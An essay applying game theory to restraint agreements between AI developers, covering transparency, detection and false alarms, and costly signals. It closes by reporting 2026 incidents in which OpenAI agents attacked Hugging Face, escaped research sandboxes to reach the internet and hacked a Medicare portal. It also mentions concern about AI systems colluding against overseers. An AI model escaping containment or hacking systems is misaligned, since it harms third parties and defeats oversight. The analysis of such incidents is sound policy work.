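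Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a much more general theorem. Some difference signal makes an outcome an equilibrium whenever that outcome gives each player at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. The signal can be a single bit, which is 0 if both principals have submitted the intended policies and 1 otherwise. Full access to the other player's code would allow no further cooperative outcomes.

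The theorem shows that a suitable signal exists, but not that anyone can build one. Although the signal is only one bit, producing it requires detecting every departure from the intended policy. Both sides must also find it credible. If the signal is the same whatever policies the principals submit, the equilibria are those of the original game. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under any signal. A further theorem shows that the best equilibrium for both sides gives them equal payoffs, but it assumes a symmetric game in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. It also assumes that the signal is symmetric and shows the least difference between exact copies, and that a policy can always make itself look as different as possible, whatever actions it takes.

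Cooperation of this kind is hard to find by chance. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to respond to each other in a more complex prisoner's dilemma. Without preparation, the networks ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was a little over halfway from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for full cooperation.

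Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how agents act when they have a similarity score but no proof of what it means. They gave nine language models a score between 0% and 100% and asked each to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 7 of 10 trials, and stopped cooperating above that. Two of the models also responded to scores drawn at random, and a player that cooperates because of a meaningless score has no protection against one that ignores it.

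Some of the models reasoned that a similar opponent would probably choose as they did, so choosing to cooperate was evidence that the opponent would cooperate too. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the choice does not cause the opponent to do anything. Kundu and colleagues remark that many have considered it a curiosity with little relevance to people or firms. The theorems of Oesterheld and colleagues don't depend on it, because a principal that submits a less cooperative policy changes the number that the other side sees.

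A similarity score gives developers a reason to cooperate only if a decision to race would lower it. Two companies may publish safety policies with nearly identical wording, and a reader could score them as 95% similar. But if one company can quietly decide to race without changing its policy, the score gives that company no reason to hold back.

### Programs that read part of each other

Many developers say they would slow down if their rivals did. Suppose two of them each adopted the rule of doing whatever the other does. They would both be following the rule whether they both slowed down or both raced, so the rule alone doesn't determine which happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general difficulty with strategies that depend on each other.

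Computer scientists have shown that programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate even if each will do so only when the other does. A program called DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. The result rests on Löb's theorem, a theorem of mathematical logic about statements that are true if they are provable. This cooperation is also safe, because a program that requires a valid proof never cooperates with a defector. A program with the opposite default cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Although this rule seems more cooperative, two copies of the program defect against each other, by the same logic in reverse.

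No company can prove what it will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies programs that have only partial information about each other. Eight simple programs, including DupocBot and one that always defects, play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives a signal, which is a set of probabilities for which of the eight it is facing. It cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents it would choose to cooperate with, and the required probability is called its caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1.

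Cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. At a caution of 0.8, with signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium exists at 0.48. In simulated populations where the more successful programs spread, every population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold and none did below it.

The threshold depends heavily on caution. At a caution of 0.5, it is 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on the text of the code. It rises as the programs become more cautious. At a caution of 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain, which requires full transparency. This agrees with what the payoffs imply about confidence, since a developer that would be ruined by a mistake has to be cautious and so has to see more.

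The figure of 0.48 measures how well a program can tell which of eight known programs it faces. A developer has no complete list of the ways its rival might behave, so the figure does not give a target for openness between companies. Some of the outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues regard the cooperation as a danger because they worry about AI systems colluding against their overseers. They would use the result to keep such systems from learning about each other.

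### Looking cooperative

A defector has an incentive to pass for a conditional cooperator. Successful deception raises what Gauthier calls q, the chance of exploitation. If half the population would cooperate and p is 0.9, the condition fails once q reaches 0.3. The incentive to deceive also grows as conditional cooperators become more common, because a defector then has more people to exploit.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a precise version of this objection. A player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with another that its opponent cannot tell apart from the original but that takes whatever action the player prefers. If both players can do this, partial transparency adds nothing, and pure strategies can sustain only the equilibria of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. For example, they note that if an opponent sees only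 how a program behaves on certain test inputs, the program can behave differently on all other inputs. Tests can deter this only if the program cannot tell them apart from real situations.

The theorem counts against relying on a company's published policies, friendly speeches or clean record in easy years, because a company that meant to race could produce them as easily as an honest one. But it applies only if both players always have at least one way to defect that leaves no trace. If every way of racing requires moving hundreds of engineers and most of a data centre, a company may have no hidden option, and cooperation then depends on how often and how soon a rival would notice.

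Mimicry also takes effort. In the example with u′ = 1/3, a defector that fools 30% of the cooperators it meets, in a population that is half cooperators, earns 0.1 more than it would without deceiving anyone. Mimicry is therefore worthwhile only if the effort lowers the defector's payoff by less than 0.1. A signal that lowers a defector's payoff by 0.2 and a genuine cooperator's by almost nothing would keep mimics out, while one that lowers both equally might drive out genuine cooperators as well. Few signals between developers separate the two so clearly, although a company that intends to keep a promise loses less by letting others monitor it than one that doesn't.

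Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) let small groups of strangers talk for half an hour before they played a one-off prisoner's dilemma in private. The participants predicted one another's choices better than chance, which supports Gauthier's claim that people are translucent. But someone who expects 70% of cooperators and 40% of defectors to cooperate also does better than chance, and two such people reach a p/q of only about 1.2. In Gauthier's example, that is too low even when nearly everybody is willing to cooperate. The participants were also judging the person who would make the choice, and that choice involved a small sum and came within the hour.

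### What a company's disposition is

A chief executive who meets the head of a rival company may correctly judge that person to be honest and still learn little about the company, because that person may not make the decision or may have left by the time it comes up. A company's disposition results from its leaders, board, owners and staff, and from the rules about who can overrule whom. If a safety team is determined to delay a model and investors are equally determined to release it, what the company does depends on which group wins.

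The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate publicly before they act. Frontier developers do much of their deliberating in private, but many people still have to take part. An individual can decide to break a promise without telling anyone, but a company needs meetings, budgets and instructions, any of which may alert a rival.

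A developer can also mislead a rival without anyone lying. Suppose that its researchers and chief executive sincerely believe the company would stop if its models became dangerous, but the owners would replace them as soon as stopping became expensive. Any visitor they spoke to would be right to think them sincere, but wrong to conclude that the company would stop. Experiments on how well people judge one another can't help with this. A rival would do better to ask who has the authority to halt a training run, who can dismiss that person, and what each of them stands to lose.

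Danielson recommends that transparent agents bind themselves, and a company might partly do this through its bylaws. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws, along with software code and government constitutions, among the devices that could serve as a program. Like a program, bylaws are written down and a rival's lawyers can read them, and changing them usually takes time. But they mostly settle who may decide and leave open what those people will decide. A company can also amend its rules, reinterpret them or fail to follow them, while a program runs as written.

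The people can also change quickly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A rival that had studied OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit board could overrule commercial interests, would have had to change its view of who was in charge twice in a week.

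Evidence about a company's disposition becomes less reliable over time. Suppose a developer is certain today that its rival would keep a promise, but thinks there is a 10% chance each year that new leaders, new owners or a shortage of money will change this. Its confidence falls to 90% after one year, 81% after two and 73% after three. In the prisoner's dilemma with an even chance of noticing a rival's preparations, restraint is the better choice only when confidence is above 80%. The developer could therefore hold back for about two years on its current evidence before needing more. A promise to spend four months testing a model is much less exposed to this risk, since at the same rate the chance of such a change before the testing ends is about 3.5%.

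## How many missed breaches and false alarms an agreement can survive

Developers that deal with each other for months or years can keep watching their rivals and withdraw when they see a breach, so they don't have to rely only on what they knew at the start. The fourth step of the argument, that the others could respond to a breach before it benefited the developer that committed it, depends on this. But with only a partial view, they will miss some breaches and sometimes take an honest developer for a cheat, and either mistake can destroy an agreement.

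### When a breach does not pay

Consider an agreement that runs in periods of, say, three months and ends for good as soon as anyone believes a breach has occurred. Five numbers decide whether a developer will keep to it:

- c is what compliance is worth to the developer in each period, compared with a joint race;
- g is what a breach adds, once;
- δ, the discount factor, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now;
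- d, the detection probability, is the chance that the others notice a breach in the period when it happens;
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the chance that they take a compliant developer to be in breach in a given period.

Once the agreement collapses, the developer gets 0 in every later period. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. A developer that always complies gets c now, and the agreement survives into the next period with probability 1 − f. The total value V of complying is therefore c + δ(1 − f)V, so V = c/(1 − δ(1 − f)).
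2. A developer that breaches once gets c + g now, and the agreement survives with probability 1 − d. This is worth c + g + δ(1 − d)V.
3. Compliance is at least as good when δ(d − f)V ≥ g.

If a single breach doesn't pay, a series of them doesn't either, because the developer faces the same choice each time the agreement survives.

Deterrence depends on the difference between d and f. A developer has nothing to lose by cheating if its rivals would accuse it just as often when it was honest. False alarms also lower V, because an agreement that will probably collapse soon by mistake is less worth protecting.

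If c is 1 and g is 3, a breach brings in as much as three periods of compliance. With δ at 0.9 and f at 0.05, V is about 6.9, and the others must notice at least 53% of breaches to deter cheating. If f rises to 0.2, V falls to about 3.6. Even if detection were certain, a cheater would then lose only 2.6 on average, less than the 3 it gains, so no detection probability is high enough. The same is true if f stays at 0.05 and δ falls to 0.6, because a cheater certain to be detected would lose only 1.3 on average.

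| Detection probability needed (c = 1, g = 3) | f = 0 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 | none is enough |
| δ = 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.95 | none is enough | none is enough |
| δ = 0.6 | none is enough | none is enough | none is enough | none is enough |

Solving the condition for d gives d ≥ (g/c)(1 − δ)/δ + f(1 + g/c). In this example, each extra percentage point of false alarms requires four more points of detection, so developers have to consider both rates when they choose how suspicious an auditor should be. At δ = 0.9, an auditor that reports only clear violations might catch 40% of breaches and wrongly accuse 1% of honest developers, which is good enough because the required detection rate is 37%. An auditor that reports every irregularity might catch 90% of breaches but wrongly accuse 15% of honest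 developers, which raises the required rate to 93%, so it fails.

More signatories make false alarms more damaging. If five developers sign and an alarm about any of them ends the agreement, a 5% false alarm rate for each developer gives the agreement a 23% chance of collapsing in each period even when all five are honest. At that rate, no detection probability can sustain the agreement at δ = 0.9. If the false alarm rate is 1% for each developer, detecting 51% of breaches is enough.

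δ reflects both how patient executives are and the chance that the agreement will stop mattering, perhaps because somebody wins the race or a government takes over. Patient executives can therefore still have a low δ. A developer that would otherwise have a discount factor of 0.9, but sees a one-in-three chance each period that the agreement will stop mattering, has a discount factor of 0.6.

### Suspending an agreement instead of ending it

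Ending a valuable agreement permanently because of one bad reading is wasteful. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out a milder response for a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but not what the others produce, and demand varies at random. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly overproduced or only that demand fell. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the restriction.

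A firm that considers producing a little more has to weigh the extra profit against a higher chance of setting off a price war. With the right trigger price and length of punishment, the two balance and no firm exceeds its share. Price wars still break out because demand sometimes falls. The firms compete even though they know nobody has cheated, because overlooking low prices would give each of them a reason to overproduce from then on. In earlier models, where firms could observe cheating perfectly, the threat of punishment was enough, so no firm ever had to carry it out.

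The developers in the example could do the same. If δ is 0.9, f is 0.05 and d is 0.8, suspending the agreement for eight periods after an alarm, instead of ending it, still deters a breach and raises the value of complying from 6.9 to 8.0. A seven-period suspension would be too short to deter a breach. A suspension is a weaker punishment than permanent collapse, so it can't sustain an agreement that permanent collapse could not, such as the one with a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Green and Porter note that firms can also reduce the punishment they need by restricting output less than a monopolist would. Developers might likewise settle for a looser limit than they would ideally want, because they would gain less by exceeding it.

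Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested the theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a then-legal cartel of American railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Using weekly data from 1880 to 1886, he rejected the hypothesis that changes in cost and demand alone explained the prices. The prices fitted better with a cartel that switched between cooperation and competition. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, report his estimate that the railroads cooperated in 246 of 328 weeks. Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry with roughly the parameters he found. In each cooperative week there is a 2.5% chance that a price war starts, and each war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one a year.

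The comparison depends on whether the railroads broke off because of cheating or bad luck. Mariuzzo and Walsh used New York grain prices to measure unexpected shocks to the railroads. An unexpected rise in these prices made a breakdown more likely, but unusual movements in a single railroad's market share, which might have indicated cheating, did not predict one. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) had also found some support for Green and Porter's theory. So the cartel seems to have continued despite false alarms for more than six years.

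However, Green and Porter's model fits the railroads less closely than this suggests. In the model, weak demand sets off a price war, but in Mariuzzo and Walsh's account, the railroads' cartel broke down after a boom. Mariuzzo and Walsh suggest that each railroad saw the boom, noticed that it had not profited, and was unsure what the others had charged. Historical records also differ on when the cartel was intact. Reports from the time show 203 cooperative weeks, compared with Porter's 246. Scholars still cannot settle the status of some 43 weeks a century later, so the railroads themselves may not always have known whether the cartel was intact.

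The railroads could also go back to their old shares of the traffic after ten weeks of low prices, although they had lost money. AI developers may lack this advantage, because ten weeks of racing might put one of them too far ahead to want the old agreement back.

### Evidence that points to one developer

In Green and Porter's model, a low price looks the same whichever firm overproduced, so the firms can only punish everyone at once. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, shows how much they could gain from better evidence. In its basic form, sufficiently patient players who observe each other perfectly can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends this to players who see only a noisy public signal of what the others did.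 The main condition is that a deviation by one player never produces the same pattern of signals as a deviation by another.

The condition helps because the players can then transfer value from the suspect to the others instead of destroying it for everyone. Suppose that in the hopeless case above, with δ at 0.9 and f at 0.2, two developers each have a 70% chance of noticing the other's breach. Whenever evidence points to one of them, it pays the other 6 and the agreement continues. A breach raises the chance of paying from 20% to 70%, which costs the developer 3 on average and cancels the gain from breaching. False alarms make an honest developer pay 1.2 per period on average, but it receives the same average amount from its honest rival. The agreement therefore keeps its full value of 10, and a developer that owes 6 would still rather pay than lose a future worth 9.

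This only works if neither side can fabricate the evidence, since each now benefits when the other looks guilty. The evidence must also be about a particular company. A surge in worldwide orders for AI chips might show that somebody is racing, but the developers could respond only by suspending the agreement for everyone. An assessor's report on one company's training runs would let them respond to that company alone.

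The theorem holds for players who discount the future very little, so developers who expect the race to be over in a year cannot rely on it. It also shows only that good outcomes are among the equilibria, which may include permanent racing as well.

### A race in which cheats may be found out

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing over a number of rounds towards a large prize for reaching supremacy in some field of AI. Each developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignores them and moves faster by a factor s. In every round, the two also share a smaller income according to their speeds. A developer that ignores safety may be found out in any round and lose that round's income. It also risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, which happens with probability r if it never takes precautions.

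Han and colleagues followed a simulated population of developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. The results depend mainly on how long the race lasts. In a short race the prize outweighs all the income along the way, and there are three possibilities:

- If r is below 1 − 1/s, developers do better on average when all ignore safety, and they do ignore it.
- If r is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), they would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway.
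- If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe behaviour is better for them as a group and also spreads.

When cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33% and 78%, so a wide range of alarming risks falls between them. More competitors widen this range because they make it more likely that an unsafe one wins.

Neither boundary depends on the chance of being found out. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is 10,000, a safe developer takes 100 rounds to finish the race, and the developers share an income of 4 per round. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and earns 2.4 in each. If its rival caught it in every round, it would lose about 160 in income and still collect the 10,000. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a developer that is found out loses its income in all later rounds, and got the same result for short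 races.

In a race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and detection becomes decisive. Safe behaviour prevails if either the chance of detection or the risk of disaster is high enough. Han and colleagues warn that when disaster is unlikely, close monitoring of a long race can make the developers worse off by holding back useful work. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone else who might benefit or suffer.

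The short race is a problem for the fourth step, because a cheat who is detected there loses nothing important. It also undermines the most natural response to a breach, which is to copy it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) note in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that a developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move does not make short races any safer. The unsafe developer takes the lead in the first round, both then run at the same speed, and that lead wins the whole prize. A sanction that slows the cheat down can help. If safe developers can bring an unsafe one to a standstill, even by stopping themselves as well, safe behaviour prevails throughout the middle range when the prize is large enough. One of their examples is refusing to share research or staff with the offender, though that would hardly stop a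 frontier developer.

These results are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the risk or the prize, and a handful of large companies do not imitate one another the way 100 simulated ones do. But the result about detection follows from the size of the prize alone.

### Leads that last, harm that cannot be undone and news that comes late

The condition for compliance assumes that a breach brings a one-time gain, but in AI it may also give the cheater a lasting lead. Suppose the lead brings in an extra 0.2 in every later period, whether or not anyone notices the breach. At δ = 0.9 these gains have a present value of 1.8, which raises the temptation from 3 to 4.8. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the others must then notice 82% of breaches instead of 53% to deter cheating. If the lead brings in a third of what compliance earns per period, even certain detection is not enough.

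Delayed detection can do similar damage, even if there are no false alarms and the others always discover a breach eventually. A developer that complies forever gets a discounted total of 10. One that breaches in every period gets 4 per period, before discounting, until the others find out. Its total is 4 if they find out after one period, 7.6 after two and 10.8 after three, which is more than it would get by complying. If each period is a month, a three-month delay would therefore make the agreement fail. OpenAI staff's concerns about the cybersecurity of its models took longer than that to reach the newspapers. Fudenberg and Koh's model of secret racing has the same structure as this example.

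Because AI is advancing quickly, a developer that cheats has fewer future benefits from the agreement to lose. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a dangerous swarm of AI systems could be 6 to 12 months away. He was describing a danger, not the end of the race, but a developer might reasonably plan on a similar timescale. If it expects the race to be settled in twelve months on average, the chance of this happening in any given quarter is one in four, and δ is at most 0.75. With the same payoffs, an agreement with quarterly checks then needs certain detection and no false alarms. If the developer expects six months, even perfect monitoring can't sustain the agreement.

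Irreversible harm can lower g, because a disaster that would also ruin the cheat makes cheating less attractive. But the condition measures only whether a breach would tempt a calculating developer, and some breaches happen through error or because a company had more to gain than its rivals assumed. Verification with a 53% chance of detecting a breach may deter the ordinary cheat, but it would still miss 47% of the breaches that occur. That miss rate is tolerable for skipped tests that the company can run later, but not for the release of a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can recall.

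The threat to resume racing is itself dangerous. A railroad price war hurt the railroads but lowered prices for their customers, whereas a race started by a false alarm exposes everyone to the risk that the agreement was meant to avoid. If collapse is worth −5 instead of 0, with δ at 0.9 and f at 0.05, the detection needed falls from 53% to 37%, because a cheat has more to lose. The value of the agreement also falls, from 6.9 to 5.3, because honest developers will sometimes suffer the collapse too. A developer that privately thinks the alarm was false, or that fears the race more than the cheating, may not carry out the threat, and its rivals can anticipate this.

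### Smaller steps

Developers can address much of this by promising less at a time. Instead of agreeing to a one-year pause, they could agree on a small increase in training or automated research each month, with each increase allowed only if a check finds no breach of the previous month's limit. A developer that cheats then risks the whole future of the agreement for one month's advantage. If this brings g down from 3 to 1 while c stays at 1, the agreement can survive a false-alarm rate of 20% at δ = 0.9 when checks detect 51% of breaches.

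Checking more often also helps when the race may end soon. If the developer that expects the race to be settled in a year is checked monthly instead of quarterly, a single breach gains it only a third as much, and each period of compliance is also worth a third as much. The chance that the race ends before the next check falls to one in twelve. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per month, noticing 47% of breaches is then enough, whereas quarterly checks would have had to catch every breach.

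That calculation optimistically assumes that a monthly check is as accurate as a quarterly one, even though a month provides less evidence. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that this loss of accuracy can reverse the conclusion. When partners observe each other perfectly, acting more often and reporting sooner help cooperation in the same way as greater patience. When monitoring is imperfect, greater patience still helps, but shorter periods and faster reports always reduce the scope for cooperation between partners who are already patient.

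Frequent reports can hurt an agreement if developers act on each one. In one example, a forbidden training run takes a full quarter, and a monthly check flags 65% of developers that are running one and 15% of those that are not, with independent errors. If a single flag ends the agreement, honest developers have a 39% chance of losing it each quarter, and no agreement can survive that with the original payoffs and δ at 0.9. If the developers instead wait for all three checks and end the agreement only after at least two flags, the false-alarm rate falls to 6% and the detection probability is still 72%, above the 58% required.

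Waiting for several reports before acting works only if the partners are patient, as Abreu and colleagues assume, and developers in a fast race are not. They have to choose between acting on each report, which produces more false alarms, and waiting for several, which gives a cheat more time. Small steps ease this trade-off as long as a breach can gain no more than a small step is worth. The gain from an extra month of training is probably that small. The gain from a discovery that lets AI systems improve their successors much faster may not be, because a developer that makes the discovery during one month of cheating keeps all of it.

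## What a developer's public conduct reveals

Without anyone's permission, a developer can read a rival's promises, see when the rival pauses or cancels something, and count the incidents it admits to. But the rival chooses most of what it shows, and the third step of the argument depends on evidence that a dishonest company would find hard to fake.

### How far evidence should move a rival

Here, a developer is "committed" if it would keep a promise of restraint as long as its rivals did, and "uncommitted" if it would break the promise as soon as it would gain by doing so. A rival might initially consider a developer equally likely to be either, then hear its chief executive say publicly that safety comes first. If 90% of committed developers and 60% of uncommitted ones would say this, the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. The rival multiplies its odds by this ratio, moving them from 1:1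 to 1.5:1, which is a 0.60 probability that the developer is committed.

Now suppose the developer instead does something expensive, such as delaying a finished model, and that 60% of committed and 10% of uncommitted developers would do the same. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the rival's confidence rises from 0.5 to 6/7, or about 0.86. In the assurance games described earlier, restraint was the better choice once confidence reached 2/3, or 6/7 if restraining alone was very damaging. The expensive act just meets the higher threshold, while the statement leaves the rival short of both. A more suspicious rival that starts at 0.2 would reach only 0.27 after the statement and 0.60 after the act.

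Many real statements are probably weaker evidence than the one in the example. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It is hard to imagine a developer refusing to write this, so the likelihood ratio must be close to 1.

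Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses the term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers can express that their work is good for society, including what they say, what they visibly do and what they visibly leave undone. Rosenstock argues that a statement of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such statements also reliably behave ethically. The meaning of an act also depends on its context. For example, OpenAI has argued that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, so a quick release does not necessarily show that OpenAI has stopped caring about safety.

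### When a costly act separates the two

A sacrifice is good evidence of a developer's commitment only if an uncommitted developer would not find it worth making. Suppose a reputation for restraint is worth 3 units to any developer, because its rivals then hold back and its customers trust it. By pausing for a month, a committed developer loses 2 units, since it would have spent part of the month on safety work anyway, while an uncommitted one loses 5. Only the committed developer pauses, so a rival that sees the pause can be sure the developer is committed. In general, an act distinguishes the two kinds of developer when being believed is worth more than the committed one would lose by the act but less than the uncommitted one would.

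Outside events can make the two developers behave alike. If the reputation becomes worth 6, perhaps because prosecutors are investigating and customers are threatening to leave, the uncommitted developer pauses too. It also pauses if it has to stop for repairs anyway and so loses only 1 by pausing. If the reputation is worth only 1, even the committed developer keeps working. Rosenstock similarly warns that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success.

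Real companies differ in ways that a rival cannot see, so an act changes the rival's confidence in a developer without making the rival certain. The table uses invented probabilities and a starting confidence of 0.5.

| | Committed developers that do it | Uncommitted developers that do it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if the developer does it | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
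| Public statement | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Costly act, no outside pressure | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Costly act, heavy outside pressure | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

A sacrifice made under heavy pressure is slightly weaker evidence of a developer's trustworthiness than an ordinary statement, but a developer that refused to make one despite that pressure would look very untrustworthy.

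If a developer says nothing about safety, a rival's confidence that it is committed falls to 0.20. That is a larger drop than when a developer makes no voluntary sacrifice, because almost every committed developer would have spoken. This holds only if speaking does the developer little harm and others expect it. If publishing a fact would help thieves or reveal trade secrets, perhaps 30% of committed and 20% of uncommitted developers would publish it, and silence would lower a rival's confidence only from 0.5 to 0.47. Silence is also weak evidence if no one has asked the question and no other company has answered it.

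### Sixteen companies and their White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues compared 16 companies' promises with public evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Fifteen of the companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reporting what models can do. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no items taken from the original wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team discussed the rest.

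OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%. xAI had not signed.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The figures differ because the paper lists Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. The next lowest score, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that they gave their trust and safety teams real power.

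A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public proof that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so. A careful company might keep quiet about how it guards its weights, so silence about this is weak evidence. Silence is stronger evidence when a company has expressly promised to publish something. All 16 companies had promised to report the safety evaluations they ran, but only five got the point for doing so. There is an innocent explanation for some of the other 11, because the same commitments applied to companies that barely develop models.

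High scores also need careful interpretation. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so helps to sell the models, and an item that every company satisfies can't be used to distinguish committed companies from uncommitted ones. Half of the companies got full marks for labelling generated audio and images, although they make no models that produce either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

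None of the 30 items covered whether a company could contain its own AI agents during testing, so rivals could not have predicted what happened in 2026 from OpenAI's top score.

### Pauses and a cancelled release

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company explained that internal development and testing become riskier as models grow more capable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause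 over security concerns*.

An uncommitted developer would probably have done the same. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. A company that cared only about profit would want to repair such faults before running the agents again. The July attack also brought legal pressure, including a demand for transparency from a coalition of state attorneys general (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026).

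These pauses therefore belong near the bottom row of the table, and a rival should not count each response to the attack as separate evidence. Three independent acts with a likelihood ratio of 1.36 each would raise a rival's confidence from 0.5 to 0.71, above the 2/3 threshold. But if OpenAI decided once, in July, to take containment seriously, the two pauses and the new monitoring may all follow from that decision. A rival that knew of one should have expected the others, and its confidence should stay near 0.58.

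The new monitoring may become better evidence than the pauses. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, according to the Russian magazine Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026). A pause ends, but the monitoring needs this computing power for as long as it runs, and the company will be tempted to cut it back once public attention fades. If the monitoring were still running in full a year later, it would be less likely to be just a reaction to bad publicity, but a rival cannot see from outside whether it is still running in full.

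Even the end of a pause can be hard for outsiders to see. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the pause had been part of an agreement, rivals that relied on OpenAI's announcements might have kept holding back for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it considered the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. Both a developer that cared about safety and one that feared customer complaints would cancel such a model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol instead, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price, so it did not leave the market to its rivals (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports both decisions).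 The cancellation would be much stronger evidence of concern for safety if the model had been reliable enough to sell and OpenAI had held it back only because it was dangerous.

A company's decision to halt a risky evaluation is even harder to interpret. If it stops testing how well its models can hack, it removes one danger but learns less about the models, and a company that isn't committed to safety might welcome saving the resources.

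### Incidents disclosed late

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. How much credit it deserves depends partly on whether the news would have come out anyway. Hugging Face had already reported the July attack when OpenAI took responsibility for it, so OpenAI risked exposure if it kept quiet. It had more room to stay silent about a breach in Australia, which the authorities there had apparently not noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

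- On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI e-mailed an address where members of the public can report security problems.
- On 11 September, staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the e-mail.
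- On 15 September, they confirmed that the vulnerability existed.

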